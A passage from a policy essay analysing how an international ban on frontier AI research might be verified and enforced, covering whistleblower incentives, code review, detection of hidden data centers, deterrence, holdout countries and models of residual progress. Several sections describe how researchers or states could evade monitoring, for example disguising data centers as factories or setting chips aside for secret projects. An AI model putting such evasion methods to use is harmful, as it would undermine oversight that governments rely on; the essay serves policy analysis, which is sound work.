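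The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. An inspection requested by a member country goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Yet no country has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) by the OPCW, which carries out the convention. The OPCW has investigated chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere under other arrangements. It also reports that 51 of its 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors by May 2025, and 107 had given no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use. So even a strong right to inspect may go unused, and countries may neglect the practical preparations for it.

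### From a university laboratory to an anonymous post

Suppose a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students train models to read medical scans. Their laboratory has 16 H100s, just few enough to escape monitoring. One of the students finds a change to the optimizer that cuts the compute needed for training to a fifth. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that change is worth about a year and a half of progress, so the MIRI draft would probably restrict it if it also worked on general-purpose models.

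| Stage | Who knows | What could act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student notices the effect | 1 person | Registered plan, reporting channel | The plan looks harmless, so everything depends on whether she reports |
| She tests it on a small language model | 1 person | Monitoring of AI use; code review, if the university is a declared organization | Easy to avoid |
| The group tells three friends | 7 people | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | A modest chance of discovery, growing with the number of people |
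| A friend tries it at an AI company | 7 people and some colleagues | Automated code review, auditors | A good chance of discovery |
| The group submits a paper | The same people | Pre-publication review | Probably stopped, if the reviewer recognizes the method |
| Someone posts it anonymously | Perhaps thousands | Monitoring of public websites, removal, a search for the author | Detection is likely, but copies survive |
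| A developer uses it in a large training run | Anyone with a large cluster | Review of training code | A good chance of discovery on monitored chips |

The student has her best chance to obey the law at the beginning. The domestic agency has presumably told her laboratory about the rules, and she can report her discovery through the secure channel. But Article IX does not guarantee immunity to people who report their own accidental discoveries, and she may fear losing her degree.

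Her report could also be dangerous. It would go to the Research Controls division of the agreement's technical body, and Article X requires this body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The two governments best able to run a secret project could therefore learn from her report how to cut compute use fivefold. Article IX provides for keeping sensitive information confidential where possible, but that may not solve the problem. It would be safer for her to report only that she had found something restricted, but reviewers could not check this without the details.

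If she says nothing and starts testing, she leaves few signs. Asking a commercial AI system a question might expose her, but running a downloaded model on the laboratory's own chips would not. Once seven people know, the chance that someone reports the method is about 7 percent a year, again assuming 1 percent per person. Article X may raise that chance because it forbids retaliatory criminal action against whistleblowers. A member of the group who reported the others might therefore escape prosecution, which would give each of them a reason to report first.

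A university researcher who develops a forbidden method is most likely to be caught if he shares it with a friend at an AI company. The friend has the chips to test whether the method works on larger models, but his employer's code is under constant review. If reviewers find an unfamiliar optimizer, investigators can ask the friend where he got it and trace it back to the university.

If a student posts a forbidden method anonymously, analysts who watch public websites might find it within hours, but by then thousands of people may have copies. Investigators might identify her from the website's records, her writing style or the registered plans of laboratories in her field. They could prosecute her and remove the post, but the method would remain available.

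Private sharing is harder to detect than publication because so few people are involved, but it is easier to contain. If investigators discover in time that seven people have shared a method, they can interview all seven, seize their notes and order them to keep quiet. The seven would still remember the method, but the authorities would at least know whom to watch. An agency that relied on monitoring public websites would learn of most leaks at about the same time as everyone else.

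After the method was posted, governments could still keep it out of large monitored training runs. Small clusters would be a bigger problem, because 16 H100s could now do what had taken 80. To offset that gain, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about 3 and find every cluster between the two limits.

### Secret data centers

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Once AI systems can do the research there, inspectors will have fewer people to interview or recruit as informants, though people will still have to build and maintain the site, and one of them might talk.

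How large a data center can be and still stay hidden depends partly on its cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what gives away data centers of different sizes. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test on satellite images, software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

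Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with active concealment, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. A government might disguise a data center as a factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that this would be easier than building one under the sea, because an industrial building can receive equipment in ordinary shipments and its staff attract no attention.

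Records of chip sales can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect many of the others could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each was about as fast as an H100, that would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but inspectors would not know which ones do.

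Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. A research ban would slow that fall and give inspectors more time, but people could most easily break the ban by using hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave estimating the size of the ban's effect to future work.

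Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify research restrictions overall. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects, and automated review would probably work best for known companies. The evidence comes mostly from other fields, since no government has tried to verify a ban on AI research. Known companies look easiest to monitor because they have many employees, keep records and depend on large computing clusters. Detection would be much harder if a small group kept quiet or a state hid both its researchers and its chips.

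### Repression and harm to lawful research

The most effective version of this system would involve keeping lists of researchers, reading their code and their questions to AI systems, following their careers, and encouraging their colleagues to report them. A government could use the same powers against its critics or to protect a favored company. Scher acknowledges these dangers and adds that even well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by applying the rules badly.

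A ban could harm work that supporters of a halt want. AI safety researchers often train general-purpose models and look for better ways to control them. Some of their methods could also make models more capable, so regulators might delay or forbid the research that a halt is supposed to allow time for. Medical groups like the one in the example would also have to spend time on registration and review.

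Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would create a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built one and could control it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. The strength of this argument depends on how likely superintelligence is without a ban, and people who doubt that it is coming soon have little reason to accept more surveillance to prevent it. Even people who accept the argument can conclude only that the monitoring may be less dangerous than superintelligence.

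They also propose safeguards, including narrow legal authority, control by several countries and transparency. Scher would have automated systems do most of the reading and pass only suspicious cases to people. Automation protects a company's secrets from inspectors, but it makes it easy to read everyone's work, and a government could use the same software to look for political criticism. Transparency is difficult when a full account of a decision would reveal the forbidden method, as in the *Progressive* case, where the defendants could not read the judge's second opinion. Control by several countries may stop China and the United States from misusing inspections in each other's territory, but neither government has much reason to object to how the other treats its own citizens.

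Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. A research ban cannot rely on that safeguard, because many useful experiments can run on 16 chips or fewer.

A government could use only the less intrusive mechanisms. It could protect whistleblowers, review the code of declared companies and check large training runs, while leaving private messages and small laboratories alone. Most of the monitoring would then fall on companies with large clusters, but the student and her friends would probably not be caught until one of them talked, used the method at a monitored company or posted it.

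## Who would comply, and what the rest could do

Supporters of a ban usually concede that some people would break it, but argue that it need not be perfect, because most people obey serious criminal laws and the rest would be too few and too poor to get far. Even if that is true of private researchers, it could be false of governments, which can pay for work that everyone else has abandoned.

### Two guesses about compliance

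In *Why a research ban?*, published on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a legal ban to keep "perhaps 99.9 percent" of people, and almost every company, from publishing new algorithms. They expect police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level.

Neither figure rests on data. Yudkowsky and Soares give no source for theirs, and Scher calls his range informal and speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. The pauses in flu research and cryptography involved far fewer people and much less money, so they can't establish who would comply with a ban.

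The two guesses also measure different things. If 0.1 percent of people carried on, that would be 5 of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, 70 of the 70,000 attendees at the top conferences, or 10,000 of every 10 million people with basic technical knowledge. They would not be a random sample. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that some of the people in the AI industry who are proud to want AIs to replace humanity would keep going whatever the law said. A few people with government funding could also do much more than 0.1 percent of the work, so effort might fall less than the number of researchers.

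### What deters people

Economists and criminologists usually describe deterrence as a comparison of costs and gains. Suppose a researcher has a probability p of being caught. L is the legal penalty, I is everything else she would lose if caught, such as her job and reputation, and G is what she gains from forbidden work compared with the best legal alternative. She obeys the law if

p × (L + I) > G.

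A government can therefore raise the penalty, catch more people, or make legal work more attractive. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence on the first two and concludes that the chance of being caught matters much more than the severity of the punishment. Drawing on his 2013 review, the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

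Several of the studies in Nagin's review tested whether harsher punishment deters crime. California once threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of a similar group who did not face the threat, a modest effect for such a long sentence. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida did not fall noticeably when people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. In a randomized trial, by contrast, the threat of a short but nearly certain jail term persuaded many people to pay overdue fines.

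Nagin's explanation is that someone who is arrested can lose her standing with family, friends and employers, whatever the length of her sentence. This loss makes a likelier punishment deter more than a longer one with the same expected sentence. A 1 percent chance of 20 years in prison and a 20 percent chance of one year both give an expected sentence of 0.2 years. Durlauf and Nagin compare policies this way, holding the expected sentence constant. Suppose that a researcher who is caught also loses a career she values as much as five years of freedom. Her expected loss is then 0.01 × 25, or 0.25 years, under the first policy and 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 years, under the second.

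The 20-year maximum in Senator Sanders's bill probably wouldn't deter many more people than a five-year maximum would. The chance of detection would matter more, and it rises with the size of a project. If each participant has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting the project, a team the size of GPT-4's is about nineteen times as likely to be exposed as a group of five, so for the same sentence, the expected punishment is also about nineteen times as large.

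These studies mostly concern ordinary offenders, who differ from AI researchers in ways that could make researchers easier or harder to deter. A well-paid engineer has more to lose from an arrest than most people do. But someone who believes she is bringing about a better successor to humanity, or saving her country, may put an enormous value on G. Deterrence also depends on the risk people perceive, and nobody would know the risk when a ban began, so a few early, well-publicized arrests might deter more people than a long maximum sentence.

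The MIRI draft also contains a way to lower G. Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast as a precedent for rewarding researchers who stay within the rules. Under that project, the United States gave German rocket engineers jobs after the Second World War. A government could similarly offer AI researchers well-paid work on medical systems or safety. This would suit people who mainly want an interesting job, but it would not win over people who publish out of conviction.

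### Losing money, jobs and credit

A ban would also reduce research even if nobody were caught breaking it. An investment fund will not openly put a billion dollars into an illegal company, and a university will not open a department for a forbidden subject. Scher expects investment to shrink as the legal and financial risks grow, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication.

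The loss of money would probably have the quickest effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models, and that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Volunteers could replace some of the labor but not the compute. They also could not easily sell what they found. Sales of illegal drugs fund further production because users keep paying, but a better optimizer would have few buyers once using it in a large training run was also a crime.

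Careers would change more slowly. The number of research staff at leading companies has lately been growing about 2.4-fold a year, on Tadepalli's baseline estimate. A ban would end legal recruitment at once, but people already trained would keep their skills for years. Credit matters most to academics, who need published work under their own names to get jobs and grants, and less to company researchers, many of whom already work on secret methods for a salary.

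A government that wanted the research to continue could pay for chips, promote researchers for classified work, and protect them from prosecution. The pressures that make mass compliance by individuals plausible therefore have little effect on state projects.

### What a tenth of the effort could achieve

Suppose the efficiency of machine learning methods now triples every year, and a ban cuts research effort to 10 percent of its current level. If progress, measured as the logarithm of efficiency, is proportional to effort, tripling efficiency would take ten years under the ban. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, it would slow to √0.1, or about 32 percent, of its current rate, and tripling would take about three years.

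Both are cases of a model that economists use for innovation. If effort E and efficiency A both equal 1 today, the growth rate of efficiency, as a multiple of today's rate, is

E^λ / A^β.

The number λ describes how strongly the pace responds to effort, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β set to zero, the time needed for one former year's progress is:

| Effort that remains | Square root (λ = 0.5) | Proportional (λ = 1) | λ = 1.4 |
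|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 3.2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 100 years | 630 years |

The last column uses the only direct estimate of λ here. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Taken at face value, this favors the proportional assumption over the square-root one, and suggests that a cut in effort would slow progress more than proportionally.

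The estimate of λ is uncertain because the data come from years when compute was also growing fast. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from extra chips. Ho and Whitfill measured effort crudely, by counting paper authors. There is also good reason to expect a λ below 1, since researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and a ban would remove some of that duplication. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines a related limit on how far research can be divided among people working in parallel. That limit matters most when effort becomes enormous, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of cutting effort.

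Without publication, the remaining researchers would be less productive as well as fewer in number. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares the least work an advance requires with and without the products of earlier advances, and notes that shared methods and software libraries can keep reducing that work across a whole community. A hidden group would have old libraries but few new ones. This moves the estimate back toward the proportional assumption or beyond it. Ten years is therefore the better central guess, and a cautious government could sensibly plan around three.

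Setting β to zero understates the ban's effect because it ignores that ideas get harder to find. Past progress needed a research workforce that more than doubled each year. If β is about 1, in line with Chan and colleagues' average, constant effort raises efficiency by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. At a tenth of the effort, the first threefold improvement would then take about 18 years if the rate of progress is proportional to effort, and almost 6 if it is proportional to the square root of effort.

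AI systems, by contrast, speed up research. If they doubled the output of each remaining researcher, effort would be 20 percent of its former level, and the basic estimate would fall from ten years to five. A tenfold gain would cancel the ban's effect. These figures all describe average progress, and a single large advance could come early.

### A country that keeps publishing

The calculation changes if one capable country stays outside the agreement and lets its researchers publish. Suppose that country does 20 percent of the world's research and that effort everywhere else falls to 5 percent of its former level. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24 percent of the former level, and anyone can read most of the results online. If progress is proportional to effort, what used to take one year would take about four. Perfect compliance by every other country would lengthen that only to five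 years. It would take twenty years if the holdout cut its research as much as the others did.

How well a ban works depends mainly on the least compliant country that is good at AI research. A holdout that kept its methods secret would undermine other countries' enforcement less than one that published them, though it might be more dangerous itself.

China is the most important case because many of the strongest open models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which also publish technical papers. The weights alone reveal little about how a model was trained, but the code needed to run it shows the architecture, and the papers often describe the training. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models were four months behind the best closed ones.

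Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The more recent four-month figure, though it measures something slightly different, suggests that six months is not too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

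Companies outside China also release open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and those from the French company Mistral. According to Scher and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, only a few times the draft's absolute limit. Holdouts would therefore start with strong models and detailed papers, whatever the members did next.

### Pressure on countries outside the agreement

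The MIRI draft relies on the United States and China to lead a coalition and bring in nearly everyone else. It treats countries that refuse much more harshly than most treaties do:

| Measure | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Chips | Members presume against selling AI chips or the equipment to make them to outsiders, and need authorization to sell other advanced chips |
| Intelligence | Members are free to spy on outsiders' AI work and are encouraged to help one another do it |
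| Economic pressure | Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, with an appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Force, as a last resort | Cyberattacks, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware and facilities |
| Withdrawal | A year's notice, during which the country must give up or disable its large clusters; force remains possible afterwards |

Scher and colleagues add that members could go further and stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

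Most of these measures target hardware. They could keep a small holdout from training a dangerous model, but they would do much less to stop its researchers from testing ideas on 16 chips and posting the results. The draft lists violations of Article VIII among the grounds for force, but an air strike would not remove a published paper from circulation, and few governments would consider bombing a university a proportionate response to the publication of an optimizer. Sanctions and visa bans are more realistic. They would hurt researchers who want to travel or work abroad, but a government that saw AI research as a source of prestige might tolerate that.

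Denying chips is also least effective against China, the most important potential holdout, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge has an emerging chip supply chain of its own. If China refused to join, the coalition would lose a leader and much of its power to enforce the rules on others.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew and then built them despite sanctions. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher suggested treating countries that pursue dangerous AI as pariahs, as the world treats North Korea, but noted that a number of countries have violated those sanctions. These few exceptions did not ruin the nuclear treaty, partly because a North Korean bomb does not arm other countries, whereas restricted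 methods published by a few countries would be available to everyone.

### Reasons to join and reasons to cheat

A country that joined could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision. If it believed that superintelligence was dangerous, it would also expect the agreement to make it safer. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement gives up the American lead in AI, which is a drawback for the United States but another reason for its rivals and other countries that are behind to join.

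Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries would comply mainly out of fear. On another page of their book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that no government that understood superintelligence would want to build it, because it would kill the builder too. They think people who expect countries to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of death. If the true odds are far worse and leaders know it, cheating would not appeal to them. Leaders who do understand the danger can threaten any who don't.

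This argument works only if every capable government is convinced. If ten countries could do important research and each had an independent 90 percent chance of taking the danger seriously, the chance that all ten did would be 35 percent. The argument also applies much better to building superintelligence than to publishing a method. Governments that sincerely believe superintelligence would be fatal could all still regard each paper, such as one that makes training a third cheaper, as harmless, useful to their own companies, and far from the final step.

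Members would also have reasons to cheat in secret. Scher described in his talk how the United States and China, expecting inspectors to start monitoring their chips, might each set some aside and assign top scientists to a hidden project. A long negotiation would give them more time to prepare. Researchers on a hidden project would have no reason to publish, so their work would not help small groups elsewhere, but some of the best researchers would keep working.

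### Whether delay is enough

Critics can accept that a ban would cut effort by nine-tenths and still object to who would carry on the rest. Their objection does not depend on the claim, which Soghoian made about cryptography, that nobody can monopolize mathematics. A ban would tend to stop large, well-known companies, which have lawyers, safety teams and reputations to protect, while secret state projects and small groups of believers continued. Everyone else would then have less warning of a breakthrough. The ban would also have to work every year, because its opponents could make lasting progress in any year it failed. It would put lawful researchers under surveillance and make each country depend on the restraint of its least worried rival.

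This is a serious argument, and the ban's designers accept parts of it. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described its methods as a "kitchen sink approach." Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, though they consider it necessary here.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban may still gain enough time even if some people evade it. They point out that the world has avoided a large nuclear war for eighty years with imperfect controls, and suggest that eighty years without superintelligence might well be enough.

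The residual-progress model gives a rough idea of what an eighty-year delay would require. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP when the ban begins would come within the MIRI draft's unmonitored range after 6.3 years. To extend that to eighty years, the ban would have to cut research effort to about 8 percent on the proportional assumption, which is within Scher's range, or about 0.6 percent on the square-root assumption, which is outside that range. With the publishing holdout described above, the delay would be about 26 years on the first assumption and 13 on the second. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would lengthen the delay, and help from AI systems, which would shorten it.

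Governments would also have to maintain the agreement for that long. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that a major country left, the chance that all of them stayed would be 67 percent over twenty years and 20 percent over eighty.

The delay needed depends on how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues want to be able to halt for decades, but think even a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. A ban with a major holdout could plausibly provide five years, but eighty years would require nearly complete participation and a lot of luck.
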